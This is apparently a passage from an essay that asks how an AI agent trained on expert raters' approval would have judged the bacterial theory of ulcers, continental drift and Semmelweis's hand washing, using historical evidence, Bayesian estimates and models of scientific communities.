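Peterson's objection about bismuth was specific and testable, and the Austrian trial dealt with it within two years. In the popular version of this story, by contrast, a complacent profession ignores two outsiders until the evidence overwhelms it. The AMA Journal of Ethics (2000) gave Marshall and Warren an award for holding to their evidence "despite controversy and attacks". Marshall called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". Peterson, one of those opponents, told Good Morning America in 2009 that Marshall had come across as a zealot.

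Atwood's essay in Science-Based Medicine supports the more charitable view that specialists moved about as fast as the evidence allowed. The acid theory had good data behind it, since acid-reducing treatment healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, against about 30 per cent on a placebo. Atwood also notes that in roughly the same decades doctors accepted bacterial causes for Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome, and a viral cause for AIDS. A profession that was dogmatic about infections would have struggled to accept those too. In his view, discoveries like this one are slow when "the context is not prepared", and for ulcers the preparation included endoscopes and better ways of growing difficult bacteria.

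The dates mostly fit. The Perth trial began within about a year of the *Lancet* paper, and the NIH panel met the year after the Austrian trial. A rough calculation shows why the years between need not have been wasted. Suppose experts start out giving the theory a 5 per cent chance of being true, and think a flawed trial is three times as likely to favour antibiotics if the theory is true as if it is false. Two such trials raise their estimate to 32 per cent. A cleaner trial, 18 times as likely to succeed if the theory is true as if it is false, raises it to 90 per cent. If they count the first two trials as one because both used bismuth, they still end at 74 per cent. On these invented but plausible numbers, careful experts would change their minds in about 1993.

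Thagard would not accept this calculation. He says he knows of no non-arbitrary way to choose such probabilities, and he offers a theory of explanatory coherence instead. The theory treats a person's beliefs as a network in which a hypothesis and the evidence it explains support each other, while competing hypotheses count against each other. The person accepts or rejects each belief so that the whole set fits together as well as possible.

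Thagard ran computer simulations of a typical gastroenterologist's network of beliefs in 1983 and in 1995. In the 1983 network, excess acid explained why acid-reducing drugs worked, and the belief that the stomach was sterile ruled out resident bacteria, so rejecting the bacterial theory gave the best fit. Warren, however, had seen the bacteria in many samples and couldn't dismiss them as contamination, and Marshall was too new to the field to be strongly committed to the acid theory. By 1995, gastroenterologists no longer believed the stomach was sterile and several trials had shown cures, so accepting the bacterial theory gave the best fit.

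This account explains why sensible people rejected the theory, but it is less useful for judging whether they were right to do so. Their beliefs fit together partly because they included a false one about the stomach, which they could have checked with a microscope. Ordinary practice also lagged behind the research. According to the AMA Journal of Ethics, only a small fraction of ulcer patients were taking antibiotics at the time of the NIH statement, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve the first antibiotic specifically for ulcers until 1996. The charitable view therefore fits the researchers better than the profession as a whole. Even so, Thagard points out that the new treatment could require up to 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea, while the old drugs reliably made most patients feel better.

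### When deference was an error

The table gives the agent's likely responses at four dates, assuming that its raters were leading gastroenterologists.

| Date | Assertion | Probability | Experiment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Denies the claim | Near zero | Probably suggests none | Usual ulcer treatments |
| June 1984 | Denies the claim | About 5% | Recommends a trial | Acid-reducing drugs |
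| 1988 | Probably still denies it | Perhaps 15–30% | Recommends a trial without bismuth | Acid-reducing drugs |
| After February 1994 | Asserts the claim for most ulcers | High | Compares antibiotic treatments | Antibiotics for infected patients |

Up to 1983 the agent's low probability was reasonable, and its error was not suggesting a silver stain or a trial. In June 1984, 5 per cent was too low, because there was now a cultured bacterium, a strong association, and a plausible explanation for relapses. A careful reader might have said 20 or 30 per cent. But the low estimate would have done the physician little harm if the agent had also told her that a trial was worth running.

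The agent's worst advice would have been about treatment, between 1988 and 1994. In 1988, a patient with a recurring ulcer had about an 84 per cent chance of relapse within a year on acid-reducing drugs. If the bacterial theory was right and antibiotics cleared the infection, her chance was about 21 per cent. A doctor who gave the theory a 30 per cent chance would expect clearing the infection to cut her risk from 84 to 65 per cent, which is probably worth some nausea from the antibiotics. At 5 per cent, the expected cut is only 3 percentage points, and the doctor could reasonably decide against them. An agent that adopted the more sceptical experts' estimate would therefore have left many patients with ulcers that antibiotics could have cured.

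The period of error was much shorter for plain assertions. By about 1993 the evidence justified saying "bacteria cause most duodenal ulcers", and the NIH panel came close to saying so in February 1994. After that, an agent rated by leading researchers would have been right, but one rated by ordinary physicians might have kept recommending acid-reducing drugs for years, because most physicians were still prescribing them.

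### Can scientists share results too quickly?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman drew a different lesson from the ulcer case. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer model to argue that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. Zollman (2009) presented the history of ulcer research as an example of why a field needs a diversity of views. The model, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe it, works like this:

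1. Each doctor in a group can use an old treatment, which everyone knows works 50 per cent of the time, or a new one. The new treatment actually works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent.
2. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better. Those above 0.5 use the new treatment, and the rest use the old one.
3. Each treats a batch of patients and counts the successes. Only the doctors who use the new treatment produce any information about it.
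4. Each doctor updates by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Then the next round begins.

The group fails if every doctor's credence in the new treatment falls below 0.5. Nobody then uses it, so no new evidence can arrive to change anyone's mind.

Suppose one doctor tries the new treatment on 1,000 patients and it works for 480 of them. She expected about 501, but a result this bad happens by chance about one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the new treatment is better fall to 0.85 times what they were. If her credence was 0.53, it drops to 0.49 and she stops using the treatment. If everyone sees the result, every doctor who was at 0.53 or below now drops the new treatment. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from the two beside her, most of them never see the result and some keep collecting data.

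Zollman ran the model on groups of three to ten doctors and found that well-connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse treatment. In the second version, the doctors could hold a wider range of beliefs about the new treatment. Those who started with extreme views took longer to persuade, which kept both treatments in use and could also protect the group from settling on the worse one.

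In the ulcer case, the misleading result was Palmer's. Zollman argues that if news of it had spread more slowly, or if the bacterial theory had had a few dogmatic defenders, someone might have kept looking and found the bacteria earlier. An approval-trained agent could make the problem he describes worse. If every doctor consults the same agent, and the opinion of one pool of raters determines its answers, every doctor hears the same verdict at the same time and few have a reason to keep testing the alternative.

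Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many more settings. They varied the new treatment's success rate from 50.1 to 70 per cent, the batch size from 1 to 6,000 and the group size from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. Having fewer connections helped only when the group and the batches were small and the treatments differed very little. Otherwise it just slowed the researchers down. They think Zollman's other finding, that a community benefits from holding a mix of opinions for a while, is more robust.

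Their objection applies strongly to ulcers. Zollman's treatments differ by 0.1 percentage points, while relapse rates in the Perth trial differed by 63 points, more than 600 times as much. With a gap that large, a single trial of 100 patients will rarely mislead anyone, and hiding its results from other doctors would only harm their patients. The model also leaves out the kind of mistake Palmer made. Repeating a study doesn't help if the stain doesn't show the bacteria, whereas bad luck in the model evens out as doctors treat more patients.

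The usual history of this case may also be wrong. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer give the usual account, in which researchers pursued the acid and bacterial theories side by side until Palmer's study appeared in 1954. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this account with a digital analysis of research published on the causes of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's study, and found that the field had already abandoned the bacterial theory. They conclude that the case does not show harm from sharing results too freely, and they suspect that good examples of such harm may be hard to find in the history of science.

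If they are right, slower news of Palmer's study would have made little difference, and an agent trained on expert ratings in 1950 would already have rejected the bacterial theory, four years before the study usually blamed for its rejection.

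## How would it have handled continental drift?

A trial of a hundred ulcer patients could show within about a year that the dissenters had a point. Geologists had no comparable test when Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Most American specialists rejected the idea in the 1920s, and the evidence that changed their minds came about forty years later. Wegener was wrong about several important details, so an agent rewarded by the geologists of 1928 would have learned good criticisms of his theory along with bad ones.

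### Wegener's case

In 1910 Wegener noticed in a new atlas that the sea floor had a similar shape off the facing coasts of Africa and South America. In 1912 he argued in a paper that all the continents had once formed a single landmass, and he expanded the argument into a book in 1915. In *Continental Drift*, O'Hara (2018) describes Wegener's evidence that a mountain belt running east to west across South Africa continues south of Buenos Aires, and that ancient rocks in Brazil match rocks in West Africa. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit together and whose lines of print continue across the tear.

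Fossils and ancient climates also suggested that the continents had once been joined. The extinct plant *Glossopteris* grew in South America, Africa, India and Australia. Glaciers had left deposits across the same lands, including parts of India that are now tropical, while coal was forming in warm swamps elsewhere. A single continent lying over the South Pole would explain both the plant and the ice.

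Most geologists already accepted that the fossils required a land connection, but thought the connecting land had since sunk beneath the ocean. Wegener objected, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *January 6 1912 continental drift*, that continents are lighter than the material they rest on. Because they float on it, a principle called isostasy, they can't sink to the ocean floor. If the land between Africa and South America had not sunk, the two continents must have moved apart.

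In the early 1930s the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis responded by proposing narrower land bridges, similar to the isthmus of Panama, that had risen and later subsided. The historian Naomi Oreskes points out in *Continental Drift* that the only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. North American geologists widely accepted them anyway. The bridges could explain how a plant reached India, but they did much less to explain how ice had covered India.

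### Right about the movement, wrong about the cause

Wegener suggested that the tidal pull of the sun and moon dragged the continents westward, and that a weak force due to the Earth's bulging shape pushed them towards the equator. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, calculated the strength of both forces, and *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, by the British geologist Arthur Holmes, reports his results. The tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to drag the continents westward, and a force that strong would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. The push towards the equator was at most 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water.

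Jeffreys was right about both forces, but his result was much weaker evidence about whether continents move. Suppose a geologist gives drift a 30 per cent chance before reading him. Wegener's forces would fail the calculation, say, 99 per cent of the time if continents don't move, but they might still fail 80 per cent of the time if continents do move, because a first guess at the cause is often wrong. By Bayes' rule, the failure lowers the geologist's credence only from 30 to 26 per cent. The failure would be stronger evidence against drift if Wegener had considered every possible force, but scientists had discovered radioactive heat inside the Earth only a few decades earlier, so there was reason to doubt that he had.

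Jeffreys also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to push through. This was a sound objection to Wegener's picture, but it doesn't apply to the modern theory, in which continents and ocean floor move together as parts of the same rigid plates. Oreskes describes these plates as the upper 80 to 100 kilometres of the Earth.

Wegener's timing was badly wrong too. He drew on a published survey of twenty palaeontologists' views about when the land connections ended. For Europe and North America, most of the data pointed to the Jurassic, more than 140 million years ago, but O'Hara thinks Wegener over-interpreted them. Wegener's map shows the North Atlantic still nearly closed about 2 million years ago. Newfoundland and Ireland are now some 3,000 kilometres apart, so they would have had to separate at about 1.5 metres a year. By Oreskes's figures, plates move at 3 to 10 centimetres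 a year, so Wegener's rate was 15 to 50 times too high.

| Part of Wegener's theory | Later verdict |
|---|---|
| Continents have moved thousands of kilometres | Correct |
| Africa, South America, India and Australia once formed one landmass | Correct |
| Tides and a push towards the equator move them | Wrong: the forces are far too weak |
| Continents push through the ocean floor | Wrong: plates carry both |
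| The North Atlantic opened within the last few million years | Wrong: it is far older |

Wegener's dissent was partly correct, so an agent's score depends on how its developers word the question. An agent could defensibly say no, even today, if asked whether his theory is true as a whole, but it would be wrong to say no if asked whether continents have moved thousands of kilometres. If raters mark only the agent's verdict on the whole theory, it learns nothing from them about which parts to keep.

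The Yale geologist Chester Longwell exploited this ambiguity in 1968. The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) recounts that he conceded drift's supporters might have been right, but said they had argued mostly from the wrong reasons and had no mechanism. This was ungenerous, because later work largely confirmed the geological evidence that Wegener and his South African ally Alexander du Toit had collected, and Holmes had proposed, four decades before Longwell wrote, the mechanism that geologists now accept.

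### Belief, rejection or further work

By 1928 specialists had argued about drift in public at length. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on it in New York in 1926 and in 1928 published *Theory of Continental Drift*, a volume by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues. Newman (1995) writes in *American Intransigence* that the book mattered more than the meeting, but doubts that the book's arguments were strong enough to justify rejecting every form of drift.

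The volume contains 15 papers by 14 contributors. Krill (2011) reprints their abstracts in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, and they show a wider range of opinion than the symposium's reputation suggests. Willis wanted to reject drift outright. Schuchert complained that Wegener's fit left gaps of up to 1,500 miles. He also argued that the two sides of the Atlantic would have shared 50 to 75 per cent of their fossil species if they had been a single continent, but they shared at most 5 per cent. Longwell thought the matching coastlines were probably a coincidence, because Australia would also fit neatly into the Arabian Sea. Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins University did not find Wegener's reasoning wholly convincing, but still gave the theory "a great degree of probability".

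The organiser, Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, was a Dutch geologist working for an American oil company. He asked his colleagues to take drift "seriously as a possibility" and reminded them of a dispute from his student days over whether huge sheets of rock had slid across one another in the Alps. Leading geologists had called that impossible too. Fieldwork then proved that the sheets existed, although nobody could yet explain how they had moved. In his closing remarks he observed that most of the critics opposed Wegener's version but did not fundamentally object to continents moving.

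A rater in 1928 should have given a low mark to any answer that flatly asserted or flatly dismissed Wegener's theory. Dismissal was unjustified because the alternative theory, that land bridges had once joined the continents, had serious problems of its own. A credence of 20 to 60 per cent seems defensible for the bare claim that continents had moved a long way. The best answer would have separated that claim from the forces and dates Wegener proposed, and recommended more work on it.

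Philosophers of science call this recommendation a judgement of pursuit-worthiness. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer define pursuing a theory as rational for someone if doing so serves a given set of goals. This definition doesn't require the person to believe the theory. It also allows a theory to be worth pursuing for one person but not another, so drift might have been a sensible project for du Toit, who could compare the rocks of South Africa and South America himself, and a poor one for a specialist in the geology of Ohio.

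Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber applied this kind of analysis to drift in 2012, and more recent work such as *Rationally warranted promise* builds on theirs. They argued that geologists in the first half of the twentieth century were irrational to dismiss drift as unworthy of pursuit, even if they had good reason not to accept it. In outline, a theory is worth pursuing if it could explain important things and tie them together, if its conflicts with other knowledge look resolvable, and if its supporters have some way of working on its problems. Drift met the first condition well. As for the other two, several scientists were already proposing better mechanisms, and Wegener was trying to measure the movement directly by astronomy.

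The physicist James Trefil thinks scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift", and that what changed afterwards was the data. The measurements that supposedly showed Greenland moving had errors larger than the movement, and the matching coastlines might have dated from a time when the planet was molten. These are good reasons for not believing in drift in 1935, but weak reasons for not investigating it, because further work could have supplied better measurements.

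The ulcer sceptics had mostly been willing to see the bacterial theory tested, but American geologists were less open to research on drift. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago asked whether geology could still call itself a science if such a theory could "run wild". Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, write that even half a century ago only a few scientists thought drift worth attention as a working hypothesis. An agent trained on ratings from geologists like Chamberlin would have learned to discourage research on drift as well as belief in it, which is the worse of the two outcomes in the decision model.

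### Which country's experts?

It could have learned something different from European scientists' ratings. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) describes American earth scientists as united in opposition and their European colleagues as receptive. The symposium abstracts roughly fit this description. Seven of the nine American contributors argued against drift, and the exceptions were Singewald and Frank Taylor, who had his own drift theory. None of the five Europeans opposed it outright, although one was Wegener and another, J. W. Gregory of Glasgow, preferred vertical movements of the crust. These numbers are small, and the organiser, van der Gracht, was hardly neutral. Europe also had fierce opponents, including the Englishmen Jeffreys and Philip Lake. Lake wrote of Wegener in 1922 that "he is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (quoted in INCOIS, *Criticism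 of Wegener's continental drift*).

Many accounts say geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. Oreskes calls this explanation false, since scientists were discussing several mechanisms at the time. She traces the American hostility to three commitments:

- American geologists valued the "method of multiple working hypotheses", which meant gathering observations and weighing several explanations against them. Wegener stated his theory in his first chapter and then collected support for it, which looked to them like bad science.
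- They used a version of isostasy, due to John Henry Pratt, in which mountains stand high because the rock under them is less dense. It had predicted measurements across the United States very accurately. Moving continents would have squeezed the crust and made it thicker in some places, which Pratt's version did not allow.
- They interpreted the past by the present, for instance by reading a warm climate from warm-climate fossils. If continents had moved between climate zones, that method became much less reliable.

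An agent could have avoided the first complaint just by setting out the observations and then listing drift as one of several possible explanations. American raters would probably have scored the same evidence higher if it had been presented this way. The method of multiple working hypotheses, taken literally, gave them a good reason to keep drift on the list. The second complaint was harder to answer, because raters would have had to doubt a tool that worked.

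O'Hara prefers the simpler explanation that most of the evidence lay in the southern hemisphere, which few American geologists knew first-hand. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* also reports that few of them did research there. Newman instead blames the final, contemptuous rejection on a concerted effort by a few opponents. Under either explanation, American raters would have made the same errors, so hiring more of them would not have helped.

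Suppose a developer in 1928 hires ten geologists who each give drift a 5 per cent chance. Their average credence is 0.05. Now the developer replaces five of them with geologists from Europe and South Africa who give it 60 per cent:

average = (5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.325

If the reward for a statement is the raters' average credence in it, "continents move" still scores lower than its denial, 0.325 to 0.675. But the best-rated probability rises from 5 per cent to about a third, so a research project that is worth its cost if the probability exceeds 10 per cent now gets approval. For "continents move" to score higher than its denial, nine of the ten raters would have to hold the higher credence, since eight would bring the average only to 0.49. Few pools of recognised specialists in 1928 would have come close to that.

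Ordinary RLHF gives a different result for the same ten people. Five prefer the assertion and five prefer the denial, so the reward model scores the two answers equally. If a sixth supporter replaces a sceptic, the assertion scores higher, although the average credence is still only 0.38. RLHF ignores how sure each rater is, which helps the correct dissent here but would help a mistaken one just as much.

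The better pool is easy to pick in hindsight. A developer in 1928 could reasonably have looked for people who had studied the southern rocks, which would have included du Toit and Reginald Daly of Harvard, the strongest American supporter of drift. But people who spend years on a theory tend to find it promising, and a pool chosen the same way to judge astrology would consist of astrologers. A mixed pool is safer than a pool of enthusiasts, and in this example it was enough for the research to continue.

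### What settled it

Holmes soon proposed a plausible mechanism. In the late 1920s he argued that radioactivity heats the rock beneath the crust, and that this rock can flow very slowly even though it transmits earthquake waves as a solid does. Hot rock rises, spreads sideways and carries the continents with it, then cools and sinks. Oreskes says that many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift, but American opposition did not weaken. Jeffreys objected that nobody could evaluate convection theories because they did not specify how the rock deforms. Holmes had shown how drift could happen, but he had no observations of the currents.

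New evidence came in the 1950s from magnetism. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, so a geologist can work out how far they then lay from the magnetic pole. British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that old rocks had moved relative to the poles. This could have meant that the poles had wandered while the continents stayed put. But rocks from Europe and North America gave different past positions for the pole, and those positions matched if the two continents had once been joined. This result converted Runcorn, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, but most geologists didn't know the technique well enough to judge it.

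An agent rated by those geologists would have had trouble using the new data, because its raters were used to arguments from fossils and might have withheld approval from an unfamiliar one based on magnetism. A pool of raters that included specialists in rock magnetism would have accepted drift sooner, though those specialists also disagreed with one another.

In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess revived the idea of convection in the mantle and proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. Geophysicists had meanwhile shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. If both ideas were right, the ocean floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, with matching patterns on either side of a ridge.

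In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley proposed that magnetic stripes on the seafloor record reversals of Earth's magnetic field as the seafloor spreads. *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected his paper, and a referee for the latter thought it better suited to conversation at a cocktail party. That September *Nature* published the same idea by Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge. Their paper was stronger because they had a magnetic survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean to support it. Still, an AI rewarded by Morley's referees would have learned to drop a correct hypothesis three years before others confirmed it.

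By 1966 British and American scientists had checked the data on the stripes and found what the hypothesis predicted. In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan, and separately Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, worked out how rigid plates move on a sphere, which combined drifting continents and spreading sea floor in one theory. A resolution date of about 1968 is reasonable, although *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021) places the shift between 1960 and 1975. Some experts never changed their minds. Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020) reports that Jeffreys called drift "impossible" in 1924, and that the section on it in the 1970 edition of his textbook was almost the same as in the 1959 edition.

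No agent could have recommended a quick version of this test in 1928, because it required magnetometers that ships could tow, a record of when Earth's magnetic field had reversed, and surveys of large areas of ocean floor. An agent of that date, or a vintage language model with a cutoff during the dispute, could at best have proposed smaller steps, such as comparing more rocks from both sides of the Atlantic or working out Holmes's currents in detail. Each step might have slightly changed how likely drift seemed, but none would have forced a sceptical rater to change sides. The work would have continued only if raters had kept approving it for decades without a decisive result.

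After the Second World War, the US Office of Naval Research paid for studies of the sea floor for military reasons, so the surveys did not depend on geologists' opinion of drift. Magnetic data were already accumulating when Vine, Matthews and Morley worked out what they might mean.

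## How would it have handled hand washing in maternity wards?

Evidence that hand washing worked came within months, while geologists waited about forty years for observations that could settle whether continents move. In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor at Vienna's General Hospital, began making students and doctors in a maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Far fewer of their patients then died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. Most obstetricians in continental Europe still rejected his explanation. An agent trained on their ratings could have cited these results, but it would have had no theory that its raters accepted.

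Before Semmelweis, Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes of Boston in 1843 suspected that birth attendants transmitted childbed fever (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022, *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*). Semmelweis also had a way to prevent the disease and a second clinic to compare with his own.

### Two clinics in one hospital

The General Hospital had two free maternity clinics. In October 1840 an imperial decree sent all male medical students to the first clinic and all trainee midwives to the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients, usually for 24 hours at a time, with the first admitting on four days a week and the second on three. Which clinic a woman entered therefore depended mostly on when she arrived, and the James Lind Library's *Semmelweis I (1861)* calls this "a natural experiment".

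The yearly figures come from Semmelweis's 1861 book, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, which the philosopher K. Codell Carter later translated. The rates are recalculated from his totals because the printed average for the second clinic is wrong.

| Year | First clinic: births | Deaths | Per 1,000 | Second clinic: births | Deaths | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
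| 1841 | 3,036 | 237 | 78 | 2,442 | 86 | 35 |
| 1842 | 3,287 | 518 | 158 | 2,659 | 202 | 76 |
| 1843 | 3,060 | 274 | 90 | 2,739 | 164 | 60 |
| 1844 | 3,157 | 260 | 82 | 2,956 | 68 | 23 |
| 1845 | 3,492 | 241 | 69 | 3,241 | 66 | 20 |
| 1846 | 4,010 | 459 | 114 | 3,754 | 105 | 28 |
| **1841–46** | **20,042** | **1,989** | **99** | **17,791** | **691** | **39** |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 3,490 | 176 | 50 | 3,306 | 32 | 10 |
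| 1848 (washing all year) | 3,556 | 45 | 13 | 3,219 | 43 | 13 |

These are deaths of mothers from all causes. Childbed fever caused 92 per cent of them in the one period for which Stang and colleagues could count its deaths separately.

The gap in deaths between the clinics seems to have depended on who staffed them. From 1834 to 1839, when both clinics trained men and women, about 63 mothers per thousand died in each. The gap opened in 1840, though the decree came too late in the year to explain all of that year's gap. The authorities also once had the clinics exchange wards, and the higher death rate moved with the first clinic to its new rooms. The account of the exchange comes from Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who visited Semmelweis in 1847. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates his article into English.

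Semmelweis began by copying the second clinic. Women there gave birth on their sides, so he had his own patients do the same, but deaths stayed high. He also asked a priest to stop ringing his bell on the way to dying patients, in case the sound was frightening other patients to death, but that made no difference.

Then, in March 1847, his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. The damage to Kolletschka's organs matched what Semmelweis had seen in the mothers. He concluded that Kolletschka and the mothers had died of the same disease, and that doctors and students who dissected corpses carried "cadaverous particles" to the ward on their hands. Hands washed with soap still smelled of the corpses, so he turned to chlorine, and later to chlorinated lime because it was cheaper.

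### What was washing worth?

In May 1847 nobody knew whether washing would work, but the gap between the clinics suggested that it might save up to 60 lives per thousand births. The results for 1848 point to a similar number. Deaths in the first clinic were 86.5 per thousand below the average for 1841–46. Deaths in the second clinic, which Semmelweis's rule did not cover, were also down by 25.4, so something other than washing was probably helping both. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves

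(99.2 − 12.7) − (38.8 − 13.4) = 61.1 lives saved per thousand births

or about 217 women in the first clinic in 1848. Fewer babies died too. By the same method, Stang and colleagues estimate that newborn deaths fell by 28 per thousand.

The main drawback of hand washing was the time it took. Suppose, as a guess, that staff examined each woman ten times and washed for three minutes before each examination. A thousand births would then take 500 hours of washing. A professor who gave the theory a 5 per cent chance of being right would expect those hours to save about three lives, or one life per 160 hours or so. If he gave it a 1 per cent chance, he would expect to save one life per 820 hours or so. Even a 1 per cent chance was enough to clear the approval threshold for a trial, unless he put a very low value on a mother's life.

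According to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025), the hospital let Semmelweis make doctors and students wash their hands as a preventive trial. The trouble started when he and his friends claimed to know what the results meant.

### Was it really the washing?

Wieger printed the first clinic's yearly death rates up to 1848 in a French medical journal in April 1849. An editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* accepted the figures but not the conclusion that washing had reduced deaths. The editors wrote that the fall in deaths after washing began could have had another cause, given the "capricious and singular fluctuations" of epidemics. Kadar and Croft think this was the main reason for the rejection, and that Johann Klein, Semmelweis's chief, rejected the evidence for the same reason.

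It was a fair objection, because deaths had already fallen once without any washing. According to the monthly records that Stang and colleagues reanalysed, 49 mothers per thousand died in the first clinic from November 1846 to March 1847, compared with 113 per thousand over the previous six years. Semmelweis explained this by saying that another doctor, Breit, had replaced him as assistant during those months, and that Breit and his students seldom attended autopsies. When Semmelweis came back and resumed his own autopsies, the rate rose to 183 per thousand in April. This fits his theory very well, but he worked out the explanation afterwards.

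Both sides could choose months that suited them. When the dermatologist Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in December 1847, he reported a fall in mortality from 18 per cent to 2.45 per cent, using two terrible months to represent the whole period before hand washing. Klein compared the last seven months of 1847, at 3.04 per cent, with the first five, at 5.6 per cent, and attributed the difference to natural variation. Lynøe and colleagues point out that the 5.6 per cent is based on a misprint, which gives 912 births in February instead of 312, and that the correct figure is 7.8 per cent. They think the error strengthened Klein's doubts. But the misprint they cite is in the 1861 book, so it could have misled Klein in the 1840s only if the hospital's returns also contained it.

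A longer run of months was better evidence. Between 1841 and 1846 the first clinic's monthly death rate never stayed below 5 per cent for more than four months in a row. After washing began it stayed below 5 per cent for 21 months, until Semmelweis's last full month in the post. Suppose a sceptic starts by giving washing a 5 per cent chance of working, and thinks such a run is ten times as likely if it does. He might have said forty times if deaths in the second clinic had not also been unusually low. By Bayes' rule, he should now give washing about a 34 per cent chance of working. He would have no good reason to stop washing, though he could still reasonably decline to say that it prevents childbed fever.

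Lynøe and colleagues call the clinics' alternating admissions "almost" a randomised trial, but Stang and colleagues are more critical of the comparison. Viennese women knew the first clinic's reputation and tried to arrive on the second clinic's days. Healthier women were probably better able to time their arrival, so the first clinic may have received weaker patients. This could explain part of the mortality gap before 1847. It doesn't easily explain why the gap disappeared by 1848, unless women stopped avoiding the first clinic once its reputation improved.

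### Other reasons for the rejection

Much of the resistance was to the theory. Most doctors on the Continent blamed epidemics on bad air, or miasma, and distrusted the idea that people carried disease on their bodies. Professor Levy of Copenhagen objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. His objection was reasonable before anyone knew that the matter could multiply. Louis Pasteur grew the responsible bacterium from a patient's blood about thirty years later. In Britain, where doctors already took contagion seriously, chlorine washing was in use before the news from Vienna arrived, so a British rater pool would probably have approved of it with little dispute.

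Semmelweis also insisted that decaying animal matter caused every case, at a time when doctors expected a disease to have several causes. In October 1847 eleven of twelve women died after staff had examined a patient with a discharging cancer of the uterus and then washed only with soap, so he added discharges from living patients as a source. When deaths stayed high in November, he blamed the air around a woman with an infected knee. A professor could reasonably have wondered whether Semmelweis would have accepted any month of high deaths as evidence against his theory.

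Philosophers have usually treated Semmelweis as a model of good reasoning, which makes it puzzling that the professors rejected his doctrine. Dana Tulodziecki, in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), argues that he was not the excellent reasoner they take him for, so there is no puzzle. Kadar and Croft dispute one of her supporting claims, that he had twice before announced a single cause and persuaded no one. They say that he never published interim versions of his theory, and that even Wieger's early account included sources other than corpses. If Tulodziecki is right, the professors had more excuse for rejecting the doctrine, although the death counts did not depend on how well he argued.

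Semmelweis was certainly slow to publish. *Semmelweiss* (1910), a review of a biography, deeply regrets that he did not spread his results more widely and says this cost thousands of lives. When he did publish, his tone was angry. The biography, Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909), quotes him as writing that Gustav Braun, a later assistant at the clinic, had demonstrated his opinion of the disease "by his 400 deaths". Nicholas Kadar's *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls it a myth that such character flaws explain the rejection. The dates support Kadar, at least for the early years, since the Paris editors turned down the figures in 1850, eleven years before the angry book.

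Attempts to confirm the theory gave mixed results. Semmelweis put infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed damage like that in the human mothers. A second series the following year was ambiguous, and Wieger, who believed the theory, couldn't infect his rabbits at all. In an editorial, Hebra had asked maternity hospitals to report whether washing worked for them. Lynøe and colleagues write that the replies were mostly negative, but Kadar and Croft know of none. "No reply" seems too strong, since Levy wrote a long comment in 1848, but a few sceptical letters wouldn't show that hospitals had tried washing and found that it failed.

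Finally, accepting the theory meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of their patients. Semmelweis accepted this about himself, writing that only God knew how many women he had sent to an early death. Klein was responsible for the clinic where most of those women had died. In 1848 the physician Josef Skoda proposed a commission to examine the evidence, and the faculty agreed. Klein, who was not a member of the commission, protested, and the ministry stopped it. An agent rewarded by faculty vote would have recommended the inquiry, but one rewarded by Klein would have advised against it.

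Lynøe and colleagues consider the resistance mainly "eminence-based", meaning that it rested more on rank than on evidence. They suggest that Semmelweis should have run a "black box" trial, reporting only that staff washed and fewer women died, without a theory of why. Klingvall's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* presents this as a lesson for medicine today and includes comments from Niklas Juth, one of the study's three authors.

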